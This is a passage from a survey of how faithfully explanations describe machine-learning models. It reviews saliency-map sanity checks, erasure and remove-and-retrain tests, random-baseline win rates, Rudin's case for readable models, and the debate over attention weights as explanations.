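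The same problem arises in larger networks. The tester needs a mapping from the network's internal numbers to the steps of the algorithm, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, nearly any network can match any algorithm. In its experiments, even networks that could not do the task came close to a perfect match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) tentatively accepts that such networks do implement the algorithm, because the mapping would in principle let a person control them, though it grants that many people feel otherwise. Anyone who disagrees has to limit which mappings are allowed, so whether an explanation meets the internal standard also depends on that choice.

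### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg approached this question by examining how researchers were already testing faithfulness. They identified three assumptions behind these tests but did not endorse them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Models that use the same reasoning must make the same predictions, so a surrogate whose predictions differ from the model's cannot be reproducing its reasoning. A fidelity test can reject an explanation on this basis alone. The converse, that models that make the same predictions use the same reasoning, is false for the two summing programs. Researchers nevertheless rely on it when they reject an explanation method for giving different explanations of two models that make the same decisions. The method may have been right if the models use different reasoning.

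According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A tester can therefore alter an input slightly, check that the output has barely changed, and count it against an explanation method if the explanation changes a lot. The assumption fails for a decision tree that judges patients under 50 by their blood pressure and everyone else by whether they have cancer. Two patients aged 49 and 50, alike in every other way, might both get a risk of 10%, but faithful explanations of the two scores would differ. Jacovi and Goldberg add that it is much easier to disprove faithfulness with this test than to prove it, because a proof might require checking every possible input. The test is also hard to use on text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

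The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Heatmaps depend on it, as do tests in which erasing the highlighted words should change the decision. The model in the cancer and kidney disease example violates it, because erasing either disease alone changes nothing but erasing both removes most of the score. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) calls the assumptions behind such tests "often deceptive".

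### Faithfulness by degrees

Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was not faithful, by finding a case that violated one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive because such cases can always be found. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn", since an explanation is an approximation and loses information. If a thousand possible explanations have to cover a million different behaviours, many behaviours must share an explanation, which cannot describe all of them exactly. There will therefore always be inputs where the explanation and the model differ.

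The argument is strongest against an explanation meant to stand in for a whole model, such as a small surrogate tree. But an explanation can leave things out and still be correct. "Asthma lowered the score" omits 45 of the 46 features in the additive pneumonia model and is still exactly true. A perfect explanation is also possible, but unhelpful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a circuit, the part of a network that performs some task, is trivially a faithful interpretation of itself.

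Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading the faithfulness of an explanation method in two ways. Researchers could grade it by model and task, and might find it faithful enough for judging whether film reviews are positive but not for answering questions. They could also grade it on groups of similar inputs, or even single inputs, so that people know which of its explanations to rely on.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general mathematical form for measuring how faithful an explanation is to a model. The researcher chooses how to measure the similarity between the explanation's states and the model's, which interventions to try and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. These choices depend on the intended use.

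*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that two very different functions can happen to give the same output for one input. Adding more of the network to a circuit can bring it closer to the whole model in general while making it less accurate for that input. A faithfulness score for a single decision therefore means little unless the tester also varies the input.

### Can a comforting falsehood get a high grade?

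The explanation in Theorem 3.1 agrees with the model on 100% of ordinary data, so no threshold for agreement would exclude it. Lakkaraju and Bastani got a similar result with real data. They used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a bail model that relied on race and gender, then produced three explanations of it. The explanation that mentioned race and gender agreed with the model on 98.9% of the test cases. The two that omitted them agreed on 98.2% and 97.3%, and made law students much more willing to trust the model.

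All three explanations would pass a threshold of 95%. A threshold of 98.5% would happen to reject the two misleading ones, but the gap between 98.9% and 98.2% is about 56 defendants in a test set of roughly 8,000. Nobody could tell from such a small gap that the explanation left out race.

Grading an explanation on changed inputs helps, but the grade depends on how the inputs are weighted. If the four inputs in the table count equally, the false explanation gets 50%. If a tester draws 95% of the inputs from the two rows that occur in the data and 5% from the two that do not, the grade goes back up to 95%.

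Whether a test reveals an explanation's errors can depend on which cases are scored together. Suppose one pneumonia patient in 20 has asthma, and an explanation matches the network's output for everyone except them. It scores 95% overall and 0% for asthmatics. Reporting the asthmatics' score separately would reveal the problem, but only a tester who already suspected asthma would do so, and the pneumonia team of the 1990s was most worried about the groups nobody had thought of.

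A graded standard of faithfulness excludes false but reassuring explanations only if the tester first determines what the explanation claims and then includes inputs that could prove the claim wrong. Some claims should be judged pass or fail instead of by degree. If an explanation is supposed to show that race played no part in a model's decisions, a single pair of defendants who differ only in race but get different decisions refutes it, however well the explanation scores on average.

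The law sometimes specifies what an explanation must match. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. According to the official interpretation of the rules, the stated reasons must accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored". An explanation that named $x_1$ when the model had scored $x_2$ would break that rule, even with 100% fidelity to the model's outputs.

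### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the phenomenon it was trained on. Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to explain the phenomenon, and that improving either one will not change this. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match what happens in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither shows whether the model produces its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes.

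DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The maps were right that the networks used the markers. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of equal size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The maps did not show that the lungs were medically relevant and the markers were not. Recognizing this required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

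Testing at more hospitals exposed the markers, but it would not expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere, as the way staff position patients for the X-ray might. If sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones, a model that uses posture and a model that uses the disease will make identical predictions on all the data anyone can collect. To tell the models apart, researchers need an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. They could edit an image or find a ward that puts everyone in the same position, but either would require already knowing something about the disease or the ward.

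The gap remains even for their hypothetical scientist, whose model tracks the phenomenon perfectly. The world could work like the running total while the model works like the formula, in which case a faithful explanation of the model would describe only the formula.

One reply is to build known causes into the model so that it has to work as the world does. Oh and Jin answer that the knowledge of those causes then comes from the people who built the model, and that the model may still carry out each prescribed step in its own way. They think a faithful explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but scientists need independent theory or experiments on the phenomenon to learn whether it does work that way.

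## How can faithfulness be tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Most tests of faithfulness change one thing and check whether another changes with it. A *randomisation test* scrambles the model and checks whether the explanation changes. An *erasure test* deletes the parts of an input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Researchers developed both mainly for feature attributions. Their main advantage is that nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds sensible, but both can fail a faithful explanation or pass a useless one.

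### Scrambling the model

A network stores everything it has learned in its parameters. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore reasoned that replacing those parameters with random numbers should change an explanation of the network. If a saliency map stays the same, the method that produced it doesn't use what the network learned, so it can't help a developer find faults there. For a linear model, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so a gradient explanation changes whenever the weights do.

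To test saliency maps for deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues made maps with a trained network, randomised the layer nearest the output, and made the maps again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights were left. In a variant, they randomised only one layer. They used Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

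For their other test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained new networks on the result. These networks memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The networks had learned nothing about what a 3 looks like, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

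The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse heatmap of regions. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM multiplies Guided Backprop's map by GradCAM's. The maps from both failing methods hardly changed even when every layer was random. Shuffling the labels visibly changed Guided Backprop's maps, but they still covered most of the digit, and a person could have taken them for sensible explanations.

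For some methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Its map of a bird still looked like a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception. The pixels also stayed in a similar order when ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. The sign shows whether a pixel counts for or against the label. When the researchers included it in the ranking, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

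For example, suppose four pixels score +9, −7, +2 and −1 before randomisation and −9, +7, +2 and −1 afterwards. Their order by absolute size is the same, and a map that shows only absolute size would look identical, even though the pixel that counted most for the label now counts most against it.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backprop. In a photograph of a bird, many of the edges belong to the bird, so a viewer who expects the network to use the bird in its classification will find an edge map convincing.

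The structure of image networks may explain part of the resemblance. For a network with one convolutional layer, Adebayo and colleagues showed that the gradient at a pixel depends on which units are active in the 3×3 patch around it. In an even stretch of sky, neighbouring patches activate the same units, so the gradient stays constant until it reaches an edge, where different units are active. The gradient map of a network with random filters can therefore still show outlines.

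### Failing on one dataset and passing on another

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a trained network will respond to the digit in an MNIST image, and that a random network may do so too because the image contains nothing else. The two networks' saliency maps could then be alike and both be right. ImageNet photographs usually have one centred object, so they might cause the same problem.

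Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use a feature that an untrained one would not be expected to single out. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged images from intact ones. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop's map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map for a random network covered both pictures. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

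This refutes the claim that Guided Backprop ignores the parameters altogether, but it does not show that the method depends on them as much as it should. The evidence also consists of example maps that readers compare by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned about, although here the researchers knew which object the correct map had to highlight.

Test results also depend on the type of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that Integrated Gradients fails parameter randomisation on images but passes on film reviews that a language model called BERT classifies as positive or negative. They traced the failure on images to the method's last step, which multiplies the scores by the image itself (minus a blank one), so the outline of the pictured object appears on the map whatever the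 network has learned. When they left this step out, the maps of the randomised network looked random. On text, the method passed even with the multiplication, probably because BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers and adding up the scores across the list cancels out the multiplier's effects.

A failure is therefore strong evidence against a method only if the original and scrambled models really use different parts of the input. If they do, a faithful method must give different explanations for them, so passing is then necessary for faithfulness. It is not sufficient, because a pass shows only that an explanation depends on the model, not that it describes the model. For example, a program could feed the network's parameters into a random number generator and colour the pixels accordingly. Changing a single parameter would produce a completely different map, so the program would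 pass even though its maps are noise.

Yona and Greenfeld worry that the condition may be too weak to be useful, since both methods they compared could meet it. Researchers still use it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) calls it a common sanity check and applies a version of it to 100 images, alongside an erasure test on 1,000 images.

### Deleting the important words

Erasure tests compare the explanation with the model's behaviour more directly. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned these tests into two widely used scores. The scores are part of a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer.

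Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$. Let $r$ be the words that the explanation selects, and let $x\backslash r$ be the text without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\backslash r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when somebody deletes the selected words, and a faithful explanation should score high. Sufficiency is the drop when somebody deletes everything else, and a faithful explanation should score low. (The name is confusing, because a low sufficiency score means that the words were sufficient. Some later papers reverse the sign.)

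Take the review "The acting was superb", to which a model gives a probability of 0.90 of being positive. An explanation highlights "superb". Without that word, the probability falls to 0.30. Suppose that the word "superb" on its own gets 0.85. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=0.90-0.30=0.60,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=0.90-0.85=0.05$$

Both scores are good. A rival explanation highlights "acting". If the model gives the review 0.88 without that word and gives the word alone 0.50, the rival explanation scores 0.02 on comprehensiveness and 0.40 on sufficiency. The first explanation does better on both tests.

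An attribution method scores every word instead of selecting a few, so the tester has to decide how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues sometimes deleted as many words as people had marked on average in that dataset, which makes the test of the model depend partly on how many words people tend to mark. They also deleted the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the results.

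On film reviews, LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate model around one input, had an averaged comprehensiveness of 0.187. The gradient had 0.142, and attention weights, which a network computes when it combines information from different words, had 0.129. Random scores had 0.058. But of the three methods, attention agreed best with the words that people had marked.

The gap between faithfulness and plausibility was wider on a set of articles about clinical trials. Attention scored 0.506 for agreement with the marked passages, compared with 0.014 for random scores. But its comprehensiveness was −0.002, compared with −0.001 for random scores, so deleting the words it ranked highest made no more difference than deleting words at random. The model was poor at this task, which may partly explain this gap.

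*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applied versions of both scores to passages marked by people, using models ranging from logistic regression to the language model RoBERTa, and found that these passages did not necessarily score well either.

DeYoung and colleagues wrote that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question. Some later users of their measures have been less careful. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes its measures, which include these two, as recognised in the literature as "reliable and effective".

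### Redundant words and broken sentences

Comprehensiveness gives the wrong result when a text makes the same point twice, as deletion did for the patient with both cancer and kidney disease. Suppose a model gives the review "Superb acting, brilliant script" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and that deleting either adjective alone leaves this unchanged but deleting both lowers it to 0.30. An explanation that names only "superb" then has a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as one that names only "script", even though the model uses "superb".

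Erasure also produces inputs that nobody would write, such as "The acting was." The model gave this fragment 0.30, perhaps because the praise was gone, or perhaps because its training data contained no half-sentences and its output for one means very little. The tester can't determine which from comprehensiveness. The problem gets worse as the tester deletes more text, and measuring sufficiency usually requires deleting most of it.

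Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the damaged images, but the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on such images.

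If removing almost any pixels ruins a network's accuracy, an explanation method that picks the wrong ones can look good. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information. They ranked the 12 useless inputs above the 4 informative ones and deleted inputs in that order. Accuracy fell quite quickly without retraining, as if the ranking had been right, but when they retrained the model after each deletion, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless inputs had been removed.

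### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed this retraining as a remedy, under the name ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image with an explanation method and replaces the top 10% with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network with the same architecture on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. This is repeated for the top 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The better the explanation method, the faster accuracy should fall. For comparison, the tester runs the same procedure with pixels chosen at random and with pixels chosen by an edge detector.

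The test takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs. At each of five levels of damage, they tried both removing the top pixels and keeping them. This required 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. Others have had to scale the test down. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repetitions, which is 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so it used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images.

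Three popular methods, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did worse than choosing pixels at random, at every level and on all three collections. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, was no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

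So the plain gradient, which had passed the randomisation tests, did worse than chance on ROAR. The gradient may depend on the network but misdescribe it. It is also possible that ROAR measures something other than faithfulness, and there are several reasons to suspect this.

Retraining produces a different network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most when the input contains redundant information. The model in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, for example, uses only $x_2$, although $x_1$ always equals it. A faithful explanation names $x_2$. If the tester removes $x_2$ and retrains, the new model learns to use $x_1$, and accuracy doesn't change. The explanation fails the test even though it named the only feature the original model used. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy will fall sharply once all the redundant features are gone, so testing at several levels of removal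 should reveal them. But the fall shows when the information ran out without identifying which features the original model relied on.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method marks exactly the pixels that belong to a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a network could learn to recognise birds from that shape.

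The shape of the removed area also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs, neither of which used the network. The retrained network's accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered, but 28% when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle. This makes sense, because a network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't do that for the middle of a large gap.

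Song and colleagues then blurred the saliency maps. Blurring makes the removed areas more compact, but it can't add information about the network because it uses only the map. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such side effects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported the same effect on a smaller scale. After smoothing, its maps caught up with those of two competing methods that produce smoother maps.

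This may explain part of what Hooker and colleagues found. They observed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. It can't explain everything, because the random control also removed scattered pixels and still did better than the gradient.

Song and colleagues also constructed a small example in which each image has two pixels and only the left one determines the label. ROAR gives the best possible score to an explanation that always selects the left pixel, whatever the model does, and a middling score to one that selects the left or right pixel depending on the model. In this case, ROAR rewards finding what is informative in the data rather than what the model uses.

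### Comparing an explanation with random words

Another way to deal with broken inputs is to compare them with inputs that are equally broken. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the 20% of words that an attribution method scores highest and deletes the rest, then does the same with 50 random selections of the same size. The random selections are just as fragmentary, so if the chosen words preserve the prediction better, the damage alone is unlikely to be the reason.

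They measure how much of the prediction survives with

$$\text{NSR}(r)=\frac{s(x^r)-s(\emptyset)}{s(x)-s(\emptyset)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for the full text, $s(x^r)$ is its score for the words kept, and $s(\emptyset)$ is its score for an empty text. In their example, the model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 for positive, "gorgeous seductive" at 0.72 and an empty review at 0.50. The two words therefore preserve $0.22/0.28$, or 79%, of the signal. If this beats 46 of the 50 random selections, the *win rate* is 92%. A method that knows nothing about the model should have a win rate of about 50%.

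Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient attributions for seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. In 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method, the highlighted words beat random ones less than half the time. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient attributions, which often gave the highest score to a word such as "a" at the start of a sentence and ignored the adjectives.

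The figure of 18 somewhat overstates the problem. Nine of those win rates lay between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other low-scoring settings extend about five points either way, so many of the nine may be no different from chance. Only two were below 40%, and the lowest was 29.5%. But an explanation that does no better than random words is not a success, and some settings just above 50% belong in that group too. The best setting reached 97.2%, so the same two methods can also work very well.

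Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with plausibility on one of the tasks, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. People had marked the words that justify each answer, and for three models they checked whether explanations that overlapped more with those words had higher win rates. The correlations all lay between −0.02 and 0.04. The comparison covered only one task, and it could have missed a weak correlation, since it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.14 or more. Still, how well these explanations matched human judgement was almost useless for predicting how well they did on the test.

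DeYoung and colleagues had already published scores for random orderings, averaged over ten runs. ICE makes the comparison with a random baseline for each text and adds a significance test. In 120 tests on the steps of reasoning traces, Basu and Chakraborty compared two rules for calling an explanation faithful. One required a raw comprehensiveness above 0.5, and the other a win rate above 55%. The rules disagreed in 44% of cases, nearly always because the raw score was high and the win rate was not. In one case, the raw score was 0.95 and the win rate 19%, because removing the selected steps changed the answer but removing random steps did too.

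Even with a random baseline, the result depends on how the tester damages the text. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the tests with a gentler method that replaces the unimportant words with words from other texts instead of deleting them. In the example above, "gorgeous a seductive an" scored 0.61, so the same two words now preserved only 39% of the signal, and their win rate fell from 92% to 68%. Of the 28 settings that used attention, 5 crossed the 55% threshold. The largest change was a fall from 86.4% to 42.6% for the model Llama 3.2 on the sentence task. Another model, Qwen 2.5, scored about 77% with either method. On long film reviews, replacement mostly gave higher win rates than deletion, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review damages it so badly.

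The result also depends on how many words are kept. For GPT-2, an older language model, on German text, the win rate of attention rose from 47% when the researchers kept a tenth of the words to 67% when they kept half. By their labels, the same attributions went from "anti-faithful" to "faithful".

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results from at least two ways of altering the text, and treating any difference between them as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible, and unlike retraining, it tests the model people use. It also takes minutes, whereas another proposed remedy, fine-tuning a model to cope with damaged inputs, takes hours.

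### Whether the tests agree

The table covers three popular methods. The first column of results comes from Adebayo and colleagues, the second from Yona and Greenfeld and from Kokhlikyan and colleagues, and the third from Hooker and colleagues.

| Method | Randomising the model, ordinary images | Randomising the model, other data | Removing pixels and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed | Passed on redesigned images | Worse than random pixels |
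| Guided Backprop | Failed | Passed on redesigned images | Worse than random pixels |
| Integrated Gradients | Outline stayed, signs changed | Passed on film reviews | Worse than random pixels |

None of the three has a consistent record. Some disagreement between tests is harmless, since a randomisation test sets only a minimum standard, and a method that meets it can still fail a harder test. More troublingly, Shanklin and colleagues showed that erasure tests can contradict one another. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* notes that curves made by deleting or inserting pixels step by step are sensitive to the tester's settings.

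One test checks whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a blank input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that methods built to have this property pass trivially. Integrated Gradients is such a method, and it did badly when researchers removed pixels and retrained the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that developers can also raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the model's accuracy.

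Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree mostly because they measure different quantities, not because they measure the same quantity imperfectly. They reached this conclusion by writing eight erasure-style tests in a common mathematical form. Some tests check whether the scores predict how far the output will move. Others check whether the output depends on the selected features, or whether those features are enough to support it. Better measurement will not make these tests agree. Sun likewise concludes that no single metric is enough for every task.

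Some researchers are more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues quote one paper that calls some of these measures too unreliable for "real scenarios", and another that questions whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for networks that process graphs. Shanklin and colleagues themselves think the purpose of an explanation can often determine which test to use.

An erasure test on a loan application has to replace the applicant's income with something, and deleting it or setting it to zero would describe a very strange applicant. The official interpretation of the American rules on the notices lenders send after refusing credit suggests a better comparison. One of its sample methods looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a similar procedure, which switches the applicant's values, one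 group at a time, to those of an approved applicant and averages the effect of each switch over every possible order.

The averaging also helps with redundancy. In the review "Superb acting, brilliant script", removing either adjective first makes no difference, and then removing the other lowers the probability by 0.60. Averaging over the two orders gives each adjective a score of 0.30, so both stay in the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues find that the lending rules justify some of the procedure's choices but don't settle others. The half-switched applicants, with one person's debts and another's income, may still be unlike anyone in the model's training data.

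## Does building the explanation into the model make it faithful?

These tests would be unnecessary if people could read the model itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should therefore use models simple enough to read, instead of attaching explanations to models too complex to read.

### The case against explaining black boxes

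Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour. Such an explanation must be wrong on some inputs, because if it matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a defendant reading it can't tell whether their case is one of the wrong ones.

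This argument is strongest against surrogates for a whole model. A statement about one decision, such as "Asthma lowered the score", can be exactly true, but somebody has to check it, and the tests available for an opaque model often disagree.

Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Such a model might use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a fairly accurate surrogate could use the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." That explanation would wrongly attribute the prediction to race, whereas the misleading explanations that Lakkaraju and Bastani built hid a model's use of race.

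Rudin thinks this may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A score can still treat racial groups unequally without using race, but that is a different accusation. Outsiders cannot check whether COMPAS uses race by reading the formula, because it is secret.

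As an alternative, Rudin offers a model that fits in a few lines. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f\text{ misclassifies person }i]+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

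where $n$ is the number of people in the training data and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. With 130 entries, the figure is 73%. A defendant can check the inputs to the three rules in a minute, and the explanation can't misdescribe the model because it contains the whole model.

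### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting these faults improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

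Rudin also suggests a general reason why an accurate simple model may exist. A finite dataset rarely determines a single best model, and many different models may be almost equally accurate. The larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This is a conjecture, and even if a simple model exists, it may be hard to find.

The evidence is thinner for images. Rudin describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical heads, throats and feathers from its training images, then adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. A person can follow the final sum, but a deep network still computes each similarity, so the person learns that this throat resembled a sparrow's without learning what made the two similar.

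When a model consists of rules, taking the explanation from those rules has a measurable advantage. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used explanations as rules for predicting loan decisions and counted false positives, which are cases that fit the explanation but got the opposite decision from the model. Explanations taken from the model's rules produced no false positives on any of the three datasets. LIME, which fits a surrogate model near one input, had false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%.

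### Simple models that mislead their readers

Rudin could accept Lipton's point that linear models and decision trees can grow too large to follow, because her proposal depends on keeping models small.

A model with fewer parameters can need inputs that are harder to interpret. Lipton notes that linear models often match the performance of neural networks only if experts first combine the raw data into elaborate features. A neural network might use a patient's raw temperature readings, while the linear model needs something like the steepest rise over any six hours, adjusted for missing readings.

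Even a small model with plain inputs can mislead, as Lipton's example of flu and vaccination shows. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a clinic has records of 2,000 people:

| | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Unvaccinated | Caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 800 | 200 (25%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Under 70 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 210 (21%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

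In both age groups, vaccinated people caught flu less often, by five percentage points. Overall they caught it more often, because most of them were old. Let $v$ be 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 otherwise, and let $a$ be 1 for a person over 70 and 0 otherwise. A linear model of flu risk that includes only vaccination, and one that also includes age, are

$$\text{risk}=0.14+0.07v\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{risk}=0.10-0.05v+0.20a$$

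The weight on vaccination changes from +0.07 to −0.05 when the developer adds age. Both models are fully readable, and both weights are faithful, since vaccination raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. But someone who reads the first weight as the effect of the vaccine will conclude that the vaccine causes flu. Readers can see from the formula exactly what the model computes, but to interpret a weight they also need to know which inputs the developer left out.

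### Attention as a built-in explanation

Attention weights, unlike a surrogate, are part of the model's calculation, so they seemed to offer a built-in explanation for models too large to read. In the networks that researchers first argued about, one component processes the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers $h_t$, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention component gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the weights add up to 1. The network then bases its prediction on the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Researchers displayed the weights as a heatmap over the words and often took the highlighted words to be the reasons for the prediction.

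Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on tasks that included answering questions and classifying film reviews and medical records. They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is deleted, and found mostly weak agreement. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, attention and gradients agreed at about 0.44 for long film reviews and only 0.07 for one class of newsgroup posts. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.79.

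A likely reason is that attention weights apply to hidden states, not to words. After the network has processed a sentence in both directions, the hidden state for "was" can contain information about a nearby word, such as "waste". A high weight on "was" might therefore mean that the network is using "waste".

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained networks while keeping everything else fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the output often barely changed, even when the original attention had concentrated on very few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network gave a score of 0.01 with either. They found such alternatives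 for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was patients the network identified as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words in the record revealed the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention with parameters that were trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any network would produce them. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 words, and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

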